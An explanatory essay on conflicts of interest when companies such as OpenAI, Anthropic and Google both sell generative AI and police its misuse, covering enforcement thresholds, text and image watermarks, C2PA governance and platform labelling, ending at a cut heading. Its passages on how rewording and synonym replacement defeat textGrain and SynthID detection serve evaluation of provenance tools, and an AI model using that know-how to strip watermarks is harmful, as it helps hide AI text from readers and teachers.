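# Conflicts of interest when one company sells generative AI and polices its misuse

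## What the conflict is and how it changes a company's choices

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A generator, meaning any product that does this, can write marketing emails or phishing emails, and can create film posters or sexual images of real people without their consent. The company that sells the generator usually decides which uses count as misuse, meaning use that breaks the law or the company's own rules. It also looks for the people responsible and decides what happens to them, and many of them are its paying customers. A company has a conflict of interest when fulfilling its duty to stop misuse would reduce its income, even if it never lets income influence its decisions.

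### What policing a generator involves

Technology companies call the staff and systems that do this work "trust and safety". According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *What We Do*, these teams decide which content and behaviour are appropriate on a service. For a generator, the work starts before release. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, describes how its staff write a usage policy, test it with outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, and help train the model to refuse requests for malicious code or fraudulent content. After release, classifiers (versions of Claude that each detect one kind of violation) check traffic in real time. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer the answer, or stop it. Staff can warn an account holder or close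 the account. Investigators look for patterns across many accounts, and the company publishes reports on serious cases.

The company has to choose an enforcement threshold, which is how sure it must be of a violation before it acts. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes automated actions and reviews that follow "rules and thresholds that we continually refine". A lower threshold leads the company to flag more innocent activity (false positives), while a higher one leads it to miss more violations (false negatives).

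The rest of the work concerns provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it changed along the way. A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern that the generator puts into content as it produces it. SynthID is a family of watermarks developed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Content Credentials are signed provenance data attached to a file, under the standard of an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A detector is a tool that judges whether AI made a piece of content, either by finding a watermark or by looking for telltale flaws. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a user can easily strip signed data off a file, while a watermark sits in the content itself and can survive a good deal of editing. But detecting a watermark gives only a probability, and readers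 handle probabilities badly. A professor who hears that an essay is 68% likely to contain AI text may conclude that the student cheated.

### Five ways the two jobs collide

A company that enforces its rules against misuse loses paying users. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before its first public sale of shares, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September came from customers who had broken its rules, and said that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The share that depends on real abuse is probably smaller, because the estimate counts all revenue from those accounts, including from legitimate work, and breaking a product rule does not always hurt an outsider. A company that refuses one customer can also lose sales to others. Anthropic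 would not let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it warned investors that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Detection exposes the company's own customers. Someone who uses a chatbot for a school essay or a freelance article may not want the reader to know, and a generator that marks its output is worth less to that person. Susser and colleagues expect AI providers in such cases to have "little motivation to generate evidence" that their tools played a part. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that each company also has an incentive to leave watermarks out, for fear that its output will seem less natural than a competitor's, and that as a result no company marks its output comprehensively.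 That prediction looks too strong for the market as a whole, since Google has put its SynthID watermark across its commercial AI products and offers a public detector, and OpenAI has announced a detector of its own.

Misuse creates demand for a remedy that the company also sells. A business that sells both a voice generator and a voice detector earns money from the detector partly because products like its generator exist. This matters even if nobody at the business wants fraud, because fraud costs it less than it costs a company with no detector to sell. A remedy can also earn money indirectly. Anthropic doesn't charge business customers for misuse monitoring, but the service makes its models easier to sell to banks and law firms.

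The company also assesses the safety of its own products. Anthropic, for example, uses its own models to score Claude's answers in safety tests, with human review as a further check. This is a sensible way to score a very large number of answers, but it also means that the seller chooses the test, runs it and publishes the result. Outsiders often lack the information to make their own assessment. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) set out to connect companies' decisions to the sexual images that people make without consent, but found that developers had disclosed too little about their precautions to establish specific links.

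A company that judges content from many sources can treat its own output more leniently than a rival's. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) cites some evidence that online platforms steer users towards their own products, and a company that labels or ranks AI content has a similar opportunity. But the technology can also create the opposite bias. A company can read its own watermark with confidence but may have to guess at a competitor's, so even if it acts impartially, it could catch its own customers more often than its competitors' customers.

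### When acting pays

A small piece of arithmetic captures most of this. Suppose that enforcement would cost a company revenue *R* and prevent harm *H* to other people. Suppose also that the company expects to bear a share *s* of that harm itself, through lawsuits, fines, departing customers or a damaged name. A company that looks only at its own accounts acts when

*R* < *s* × *H*

or, put another way, when *s* is greater than *R* divided by *H*.

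In an invented example, a company's systems flag 1,000 accounts, each of which pays $200 a year. Abusers hold 600 of them, and each abuser does $1,000 of harm a year to outsiders. The other 400 users are innocent, but the company cannot tell which they are. Banning everyone costs the company $200,000 a year and prevents $600,000 of harm, so the company gains only if it would otherwise bear more than a third of that harm. If it expects to bear a tenth, the abuse costs it $60,000 a year while the accounts bring in $200,000, so leaving them open is more profitable.

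With a perfect detector, the company would ban only the 600 abusers and lose $120,000. It would come out ahead if it bore more than a fifth of the harm. If it bears less than that, it has no financial reason to pay for a better detector.

The enforcement threshold follows from the same numbers. For each account, the company compares $200 with the probability that the account is abusive times the company's share of $1,000.

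| Share of the harm the company bears | How sure it must be before a ban pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 20% |
| 50% | more than 40% |
| 25% | more than 80% |
| 20% or less | a ban never pays |

Larger customers are less likely to be banned. If an account paid $600 a year and did the same $1,000 of harm, a company that bore half the harm would lose money by banning it, however strong the evidence of misuse. Companies sometimes make this calculation explicitly. Meta, for example, set internal limits on how much revenue enforcement could cost.

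Hua and Spier derive the condition formally for a platform that charges businesses to reach its users. Each harmful business that stays pays a price *p* and brings an expected legal bill of *θw*, where *θ* is the chance that the business harms someone and *w* is what a court would then make the platform pay. The platform spends money on finding harmful businesses only if *p* is less than *θw*. When it is, the platform adds effort until the last bit costs as much as it saves. If the platform has no liability and harmful businesses are too poor to be worth suing, it makes no effort. The result also holds when the victims are bystanders, which brings it close to the case of an AI generator whose customers defraud or humiliate people who never signed up for it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without algebra, arguing that AI companies do not bear the full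 social cost of what they do and will tend to skimp on oversight that does not raise profits.

This theory cannot show that any particular company behaved badly. Nobody outside a company is likely to know *s*, and the company itself may have only a vague idea of it.

The arithmetic also counts the 400 innocent users only as $80,000 of lost revenue. It leaves out their own losses, such as saved work or a tool their business runs on. If each of them lost more than $1,000 beyond the subscription price, the ban would cost the company and the innocent users more than it saved the victims, but a company that bore all the harm to victims would still go ahead. Hua and Spier similarly find that heavy liability can lead a platform to police too much, because it ignores the losses of those it blocks. But they also find that a platform that sometimes bans good customers has less reason to look for bad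 ones, because it loses revenue with each mistake.

Other omissions matter mainly in practice. Enforcement costs money for staff and computing. A banned abuser may return the next day under a new name, so the ban may prevent less harm than it seems to. A company can also warn a user or switch off one feature instead of closing the account. How the company earns its money may also affect its choice. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models a platform that moderates to maximise revenue and examines whether advertising and subscriptions lead it to different policies.

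### The case for keeping both jobs in one company

Some of the policing is very hard for outsiders to do. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Finding the pattern requires logs, which the seller already has. The seller is also the only one who can insert a watermark during generation. Susser and colleagues point out that in most current schemes the generator and the detector share a secret key, so anyone who holds the detector could forge the watermark. A public detector also helps people evade it, since they can query it until they learn what gets past.

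A company's knowledge of its own product also helps it police misuse. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, and it built new detection methods before launch. An outside inspector without early access would have discovered this later, probably around the same time as spammers did.

The seller also has selfish reasons to police misuse. Hua and Spier note that platforms want to attract and keep users over the long run. In their model of an online shop, where buyers can see the platform's efforts and bear all the harm themselves, the platform polices enough even without liability. The incentive weakens when buyers cannot see the effort or when the harm falls on someone else. Both conditions are common with AI generators. For example, the target of a faked sexual image is usually not a subscriber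 the company risks losing.

Business customers put more pressure on a company, and not always in the same direction. With its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping their data for 30 days to detect misuse. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept, and The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* describes some as "put off". In September 2026, Anthropic responded by letting customers hold the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring continues, but the warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. By late November, business customers could keep their prompts and the model's responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

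The customers had good reasons to want this arrangement, though one could also read it as a seller loosening its policing to save sales. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says they objected to who would do the reviewing. They also wanted protection against cyberattacks, including those that use stolen credentials. The arrangement seems well suited to catching an intruder or a rogue employee, but weaker when the customer itself is the abuser, because the warning then goes to the abuser. Help Net Security notes that the more than 100 companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

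Liability directly raises *s*, the share of the harm that a company expects to bear. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes commercial incentives to release models as fast as possible, and treats regulation, liability and transparency as the counterweights. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For the largest harms, *s* may therefore be small even under strict law. A company can also write a duty to consider the people it affects into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, but gives no formula for doing so.

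The two main alternatives are structural separation and independent audit. Structural separation places selling and policing in different organisations through internal barriers, a ban on doing both, or a forced sale. In an independent audit, an outsider with access to the evidence examines the company without depending on it for the result. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves the policing with very large platforms but requires them to assess their own risks and pay for yearly audits. Because the platforms pay their auditors, it remains unclear how independent those auditors can be.

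A company may miss an abuser or omit a label because of technical limits, privacy or expense rather than greed, so the failure alone proves little. Four questions help narrow down the cause. What did customers pay the company for, and how much of that money depended on the misuse? What did the company know at the time? A company that could not detect an abuse is in a different position from one whose staff had measured and documented it. What did the company then do, and did it do less when the customers involved brought in more money? Who outside the company could check the answers?

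## OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI sells the ChatGPT chatbot. In January 2023, two months after launching it, the company released a classifier, a tool that read a finished text of at least 1,000 characters and judged from the writing whether AI had produced it. The classifier caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to Digital Trends' *An accurate ChatGPT watermarking tool may exist, but OpenAI won’t release it*. TechSpot reported that OpenAI shut it down that July because of its low accuracy.

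At those rates, the classifier can wrongly accuse more students than it catches. If a teacher checks 100 essays, of which AI wrote 20, the classifier catches 26% of the 20, or about 5, and misses the other 15. It also wrongly flags 9% of the 80 essays that students wrote, or about 7. If AI wrote half the essays, the classifier would flag 13 correctly and 4 or 5 wrongly, but a teacher rarely knows how many essays AI wrote. So OpenAI had a sound technical reason to withdraw the classifier, even if the withdrawal also suited its customers.

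### How a text watermark works

OpenAI was also working on a watermark, which would let a detector identify the model's text without guessing from its style. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random using those probabilities. To add a watermark, the software combines a secret key with the preceding words to produce a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can reproduce. That number determines which tokens to favour next, and the model draws from the adjusted probabilities.

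*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example from Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania and first author on OpenAI's technical paper about its current watermark. A model completing the sentence "The weather today is very ..." is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still comes up half the time, so a reader wouldn't notice the watermark, but someone who holds the key knows which word it favoured.

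To test a passage, the detector works out which word the key favoured at each point and checks whether the passage uses it. A human writer doesn't know the key, so they pick favoured words only by chance. In a hypothetical passage with 200 choices like the one about the weather, a person would pick the favoured word about 100 times and a watermarked model about 140 times. A detector that flags any passage with 117 or more matches would wrongly flag about 1% of human passages and catch nearly all the watermarked ones. With only 20 choices, the threshold would have to be 16 matches to keep false positives below 1%, and only about a quarter of watermarked passages would reach it.

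Real prose offers fewer free choices than this. The answer to a maths problem or a line of code leaves little room for alternatives, so the watermark's signal is weak. Editing also weakens it. Replacing a word removes that word's signal and can spoil the test for the next few words, because the key scores each word based on the words before it.

### What OpenAI had found out by 2024

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working watermark and detector. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. It had been ready for about a year, and staff had argued over it for almost two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) and TechSpot.

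In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's article, quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% of them believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Close to 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor didn't.

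Some of the coverage left out that last condition. TechSpot wrote that 30% of users would use the chatbot less if OpenAI brought in watermarks, and Digital Trends wrote that they would switch to a different model. The condition matters because it makes the problem one of adding watermarks before rivals do, rather than simply one of users disliking them.

Suppose two companies each earn $100 from their chatbots. If only one watermarks its text, $10 of its sales moves to the other. If both do, each loses only $2, from customers who give up on chatbots or find a smaller provider. A company whose rival doesn't watermark therefore earns $100 without a watermark and $90 with one. If the rival does watermark, the company earns $110 without a watermark and $98 with one. Each company earns more without a watermark in either case, so neither adds one, even if both would happily give up $2 for the public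 benefit. A law that binds both companies cuts the cost of watermarking from $10 to $2.

These figures are made up, and there are no real ones in the survey. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and using ChatGPT "less" could mean using it for one fewer essay a term. The reluctant users were not necessarily cheats, since an honest user who expects a false accusation has good reason to prefer a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text.

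Willison also argues that a student determined to cheat can pick any capable model that has no watermark, so a company that acts alone loses business and catches few cheats. This makes OpenAI's motives hard to judge, because rivals without watermarks gave it both a commercial reason to wait and a respectable one it could give in public.

### OpenAI's reasons, and Google's decision

OpenAI responded to the Journal's report by updating its blog post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The post described the watermark as highly accurate and able to survive local changes such as paraphrasing. But translating the text or having another model reword it weakened the watermark so much that bad actors could easily get round it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid because English isn't their first language. The company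 had put images and audio first because many people considered them riskier.

The post also said that even a low rate of false positives would produce many errors at scale. A detector that is wrong about one human text in a thousand would wrongly flag 10,000 out of 10 million. OpenAI was therefore looking at signed metadata, which produces no false positives. Metadata would protect innocent writers, but anyone who wanted to hide the use of AI could remove it.

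Google released a text watermark despite facing much the same difficulties. It built SynthID for text into its Gemini chatbot and published the method in *Nature* in October 2024 as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The model draws several candidate tokens and chooses among them in a knockout tournament, where the secret key helps decide each round. To check whether watermarking reduced quality, Google sent a random share of live Gemini requests to a watermarked version of the model and compared its rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the unwatermarked version. It found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses.

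That result removes one possible objection, that a watermark would make answers noticeably worse, though OpenAI's post had not relied on it. It is little help in judging the danger in OpenAI's survey, that users would go elsewhere on learning that a detector could identify the text, because a thumbs-down records only that a user disliked an answer. Google may also have had less to lose, since it earns most of its money from advertising.

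Google's release weakens the argument about rewriting. Heavy rewording damages SynthID too, but Google evidently thought a watermark was worth having even if a determined person could remove it. Many people never try to remove one. Without a watermark, most AI text passes unnoticed. CEPA, a think tank, cites University of Reading research in which 94% of fully AI-written exam answers in real assessments went undetected.

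The stigma argument is stronger. A watermark shows that AI was used on a text but not how much, and CEPA points out that it can't distinguish a student who had AI write the whole essay from one who asked for help with the English. The watermark Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2026 has this problem. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that it flags text Claude has only proofread, which the EU's rules exempt. The harm depends mainly on who has the detector, because a recruiter can't hold a watermark against an applicant without being able to see it.

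### The law changes, and OpenAI follows

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as 樊 notes. The European Commission published a code of practice in June to help implement it. The code doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the rules by August, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society.

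OpenAI backed the code on the day it was published, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). On 31 July, two days before the duty began, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it was still working to extend its provenance measures to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". On 5 October, it announced in a note added to an earlier post, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was expanding the work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

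OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, works much like the one in Li's example. The key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from that set. In the EU, OpenAI applies the watermark by default to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, on free and paid plans. ChatGPT users elsewhere don't get it. Businesses using OpenAI's programming interface can switch it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI says a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as quoted in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

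Very few people can check text for the watermark. OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector from research, academic and similar institutions that study provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results. Other uses are excluded for now, such as a teacher checking an essay or a publisher checking a manuscript. Turning on the watermark for its own text doesn't give a business access to the detector either. The first outside partners include John Thickstun of Cornell University, who co-wrote *From Forensics to Ecosystems* with Susser and Vidan. By contrast, anyone can check image and audio files on a page OpenAI runs.

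OpenAI says it limited access because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Its test results support the worry about missed watermarks more than the one about false positives. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. The table applies these rates to the teacher's 100 essays and assumes, in the detector's favor, that all 20 AI essays came from a watermarked ChatGPT.

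| Detector | AI essays caught, out of 20 | Human essays wrongly flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 classifier | 5 | 7 |
| textGrain, 400 tokens on psychology, unedited | 19 | 1 |
| textGrain, a tenth of the words replaced | 13 | 1 |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words replaced | 3 | 1 |

These figures suggest that the watermark would lead to few false accusations against students, mostly avoiding the problem that made the classifier fail, although students could escape detection by editing their essays. Detection also varies by language. OpenAI ran 500 test prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages and initially detected 69% of the Spanish texts but only 42% of the Romanian ones. It can strengthen the watermark signal where detection is poor.

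OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. It also reports that textGrain matched or outperformed SynthID for text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in OpenAI's documents. Some outside analysis has begun, though it comes from Li's own university. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) compares textGrain with an older scheme, Gumbel-max, in which the key alone determines each next token. Gumbel-max gives a strong signal, but the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. OpenAI designed textGrain to keep answers varied, which makes the watermark harder to detect.

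Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee work out the price for long texts. In a text of *n* tokens, let the share that still carries the watermark after editing shrink in proportion to *n*<sup>−*p*</sup>, and let the chance that the next token is something other than the model's favourite shrink in proportion to *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>. Larger values of *p* and *q* mean heavier editing and more predictable text. As texts grow longer, a detector can reliably find a Gumbel-max watermark if

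2*p* + *q* < 1

but can find textGrain, in its basic form, only if

2*p* + 2*q* < 1.

For unedited text, *p* is zero. If *q* is two thirds, which at 1,000 tokens corresponds to a model that gives its most likely next token a probability of about 99% at each step, Gumbel-max passes the test and textGrain fails. The paper also describes a toy scheme that gives up no more randomness than textGrain and still passes, so the weakness comes from textGrain's particular design and isn't unavoidable in a scheme that preserves variety.

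### What the change reveals about the refusal

OpenAI's conduct fits the first-mover explanation well. It didn't release its watermark while doing so was voluntary, introduced one about two months after a law began to bind its competitors as well, and made it the default only where that law applies. The old technical objection still applies because rewording defeats the watermark, as OpenAI admits. OpenAI therefore can't have thought this weakness made a release pointless. The weakness was a reason to wait, but it mattered less once waiting meant breaking the law.

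A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI may have spent some of the delay developing and testing its own watermark. OpenAI says it built textGrain because it wanted more control than SynthID offered over the balance between detectability and varied answers. It also found that watermarking made no difference to thumbs-down rates or other product measures in ChatGPT, which a company would want to know before a launch. But Google had released its text watermark as open-source software (InfoQ, 2026), so OpenAI didn't have to wait for its own if it wanted one sooner.

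The restricted detector is just as ambiguous. It protects the non-native speakers OpenAI was worried about and makes the watermark harder to probe for weaknesses, but it also means that a paying customer who passes off ChatGPT's work as their own is very unlikely to be caught by the watermark. OpenAI could have restricted the detector in the same way in 2024. That would have addressed most of the objection about stigma, but a watermark that hardly anyone could read would have been of little use to the public.

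TechSpot concluded in 2024 that the survey of users was probably the main reason for the delay. That is plausible, but the Journal's findings, as reported, show only that OpenAI knew about the commercial risk, not that the risk caused the delay. Staff who worried about non-native speakers may have persuaded the company to wait.

OpenAI's competitors have since moved further than it has. Google marks most of its AI text, according to ACS. Every Claude model launched since 2 August carries a watermark that users can't turn off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and the French company Mistral published its own text watermark on 2 December. Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, describes one leading provider that marks text worldwide because it can't yet limit the feature by region. Outside the EU, ChatGPT is therefore now the unmarked rival that its users had in mind in the 2023 survey.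 In the two-company example, that is the most profitable position. Anthropic's usage figures from outside the EU would therefore test the survey better than anything OpenAI could measure inside the EU, where the law binds both companies.

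## Labelling standards run by companies that sell generators

In 2024, OpenAI began labelling its images with Content Credentials, signed records that follow a standard from the industry group C2PA. It did so before California or the EU required labels, and about two years before it watermarked text. Companies that offer generators hold most of the seats on the committee that runs C2PA, and some also own the social networks where people see the images. These companies therefore influence how the label works, which products qualify to issue it and whether people see it.

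### How a Content Credential works

A credential has three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, for example that a program created or edited it. One required assertion ties the credential to the file, typically with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if they change. The claim connects the assertions to the signer. The signature, which the signer's software produces with a secret key, seals the claim. A certificate authority issues a certificate that links the key to the product.

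Suppose a picture editor receives an image with a credential from OpenAI. Her software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature against the certificate and traces the certificate back to C2PA's trust list, which names the authorities that C2PA accepts. A time stamp can show that the product signed the file while its certificate was valid, so the credential still works after the certificate expires. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares the service that issues these stamps to a notary. If every check succeeds, the editor knows that an OpenAI product signed this exact file, but not whether the picture is accurate or who asked for it.

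Anyone can make a certificate and sign a record with it, so the signature is worth little without the trust list. Web browsers rely on similar lists, and browser makers have removed certificate authorities they no longer trusted.

A credential can be lost by accident. A screenshot doesn't include it, and social networks often destroy it when they resize or compress an upload. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credential elsewhere and put a watermark in the image that links to the copy. Without a watermark, software can search for the copy using a fingerprint, which is a set of features calculated from the image. Fingerprints are inexact, so C2PA recommends that a person review the match.

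OpenAI's checking software looks for a watermark in a file's pixels or sound and, if it finds one, reports that the file came from OpenAI's tools. The watermark carries less information than a credential, which can also record when the file was made and what happened to it afterwards.

### Who runs C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-authentication company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024, according to C2PA's news archive. By that September the committee had 11 members, according to C2PA (2024). Six of them offer generators: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five were the BBC, Intel, Sony, Truepic and the advertising group Publicis. TikTok, which has generative features in its app, joined in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). C2PA's chair, Clement Wolf, is a director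 in Google's trust and safety department, according to his profile page at the think tank ITIF (*Clement Wolf*).

The steering committee also has the final say over which products conform to the standard. A task force runs the conformance programme day to day, and its co-chairs include employees of Arm and Google, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the programme's highest level. Nothing suggests that the phone didn't deserve it, but a Google employee helped lead the task force that ran the programme.

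Applicants sign a legal agreement, send in diagrams and documents about their product's security, and answer questions from the programme's staff. When the programme started in June 2025, it relied on companies to declare that they met the requirements. Scott Perry, who helped design it, said shortly before the launch that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). He expected independent checks to come later. By September 2025, C2PA had not commissioned an outside review of its specifications, though it knew of two that government agencies had published.

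Conformance also means only that a generator writes and signs its records correctly, or that a checker reads them correctly. C2PA describes adoption as "opt-in", so a social network can sit on the steering committee without showing its users any credentials.

Camera makers and news organisations have some influence on the steering committee through Sony and the BBC, but civil society has no seat. AgentWiki lists the human rights group WITNESS as an ordinary member of C2PA, which entitles it to join the technical working group. The working group writes the specification and decides by consensus, and one of its task forces deals with threats and harms. WITNESS can therefore argue for changes to the standard, but the steering committee governs how C2PA applies it.

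News organisations have also built their own list of verified publishers, which is kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news standards body. C2PA's trust list covers products, so it can support a record that a particular camera took a picture, but it doesn't establish which newspaper published it. IPTC describes an image on the Canadian broadcaster CBC's website that carries a certificate from the publisher list.

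### OpenAI adopts Google's watermark

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes this as the first time a major competitor had built SynthID into its output.

OpenAI opened its public checking page at the same time. The page looks for both credentials and watermarks, but it covers only OpenAI's output and gives no conclusion when it finds no signal. This caution is justified because, according to OpenAI, a file may predate the watermark, come from an unsupported product, or have lost its signal through cropping or compression. But a result of no signal is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a picture is real, because a genuine photograph, an image from another company's generator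 and an OpenAI image with a damaged watermark all get the same answer.

As with text watermarks, it matters who holds the secret key. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Google, OpenAI or both hold the key for OpenAI's images, but it said that its page detects SynthID watermarks "originating from OpenAI", so the two companies' marks must differ. If Google holds OpenAI's key, it could recognise a competitor's images wherever it finds them, and OpenAI has to trust Google not to misuse the key. If only OpenAI holds the key, Google depends on OpenAI to identify those images.

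The arrangement could still reduce the bias that arises when each company can read only its own watermark. Google's checking tools have also begun to read C2PA credentials, according to The Verge (2026), so they can identify an OpenAI image without the watermark key if the image still has its credential.

Outsiders can verify a credential themselves with open-source software, but when only a SynthID watermark remains, they have to send the file to a company and trust the reply. In January 2026 The Intercept asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check a picture that the White House had posted of an activist crying during her arrest. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. Later it described the picture as authentic without mentioning SynthID, and in a third test it reported that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI. Google said it could not reproduce the first result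 and never explained why the results differed.

The Intercept already had good evidence that someone had altered the picture, because an official had posted a version without tears less than an hour earlier. But it couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a false negative, because no independent test for the watermark was easily available (*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, 2026). The chatbot may have been at fault rather than the watermark detector, and an outsider can't tell which.

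An outsider can test a detector's overall accuracy by generating images and counting how many it recognises, then counting how many real photographs it wrongly flags. This gives an error rate, but it can't settle a dispute about one picture.

### Do social networks show the labels?

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried a credential, and posted it to eight social platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One clip isn't enough to establish how often a platform fails, but removal by all eight suggests that it was routine.

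Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that autumn on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It repeated the test in March 2026 with material made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Test | Material | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 platform |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 posts (33%); Pinterest did best, at 55% |
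| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about 50%; TikTok about a third; Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two tests. The results depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and the device that uploaded it, so a different mix of files would give different percentages. These percentages are not estimates of how much of the AI content on Instagram carries a label. But the platforms failed to label a great deal of material from well-known generators, which should be the easiest kind to label.

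Compressing an uploaded file removes its credentials, but a platform can read them first, so compression doesn't explain the missing labels. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the 2025 findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

In 2025 TikTok labelled videos from its own tool and missed all the others, the opposite of what a company might do to protect its own generator. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own tools. By March 2026 Google was adding credentials more consistently, but Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, still didn't seem to add them to images and videos from its meta.ai site, according to Indicator. Meta used a simpler tag, and Instagram recognised some of the tagged images. LinkedIn, TikTok and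 YouTube did not, and IPTC concludes that they weren't looking for the tag. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has also expressed concern about inconsistent labelling of output from Meta's tools, though it relied on outside reports.

This pattern looks more like neglect than an attempt to hide AI content. Neglect can still come from a conflict of interest, because labels cost money to build and bring in little or no revenue. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

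Sora offers more direct evidence that revenue affects labelling. According to the Post, in October 2025 subscribers to OpenAI's "pro" plan could download some videos without the visible watermark, and the version for developers added neither that watermark nor a credential. Customers who paid more could therefore get less conspicuous labels, although a film-maker may have legitimate reasons for not wanting a logo. OpenAI has since become stricter about labelling images, and those made through its API now carry both a credential and SynthID.

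Companies' own figures are more favourable. According to C2PA, TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated by July 2026. That total includes labels that creators added themselves, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it without knowing how much AI content TikTok carried.

### California makes the seller provide the detector

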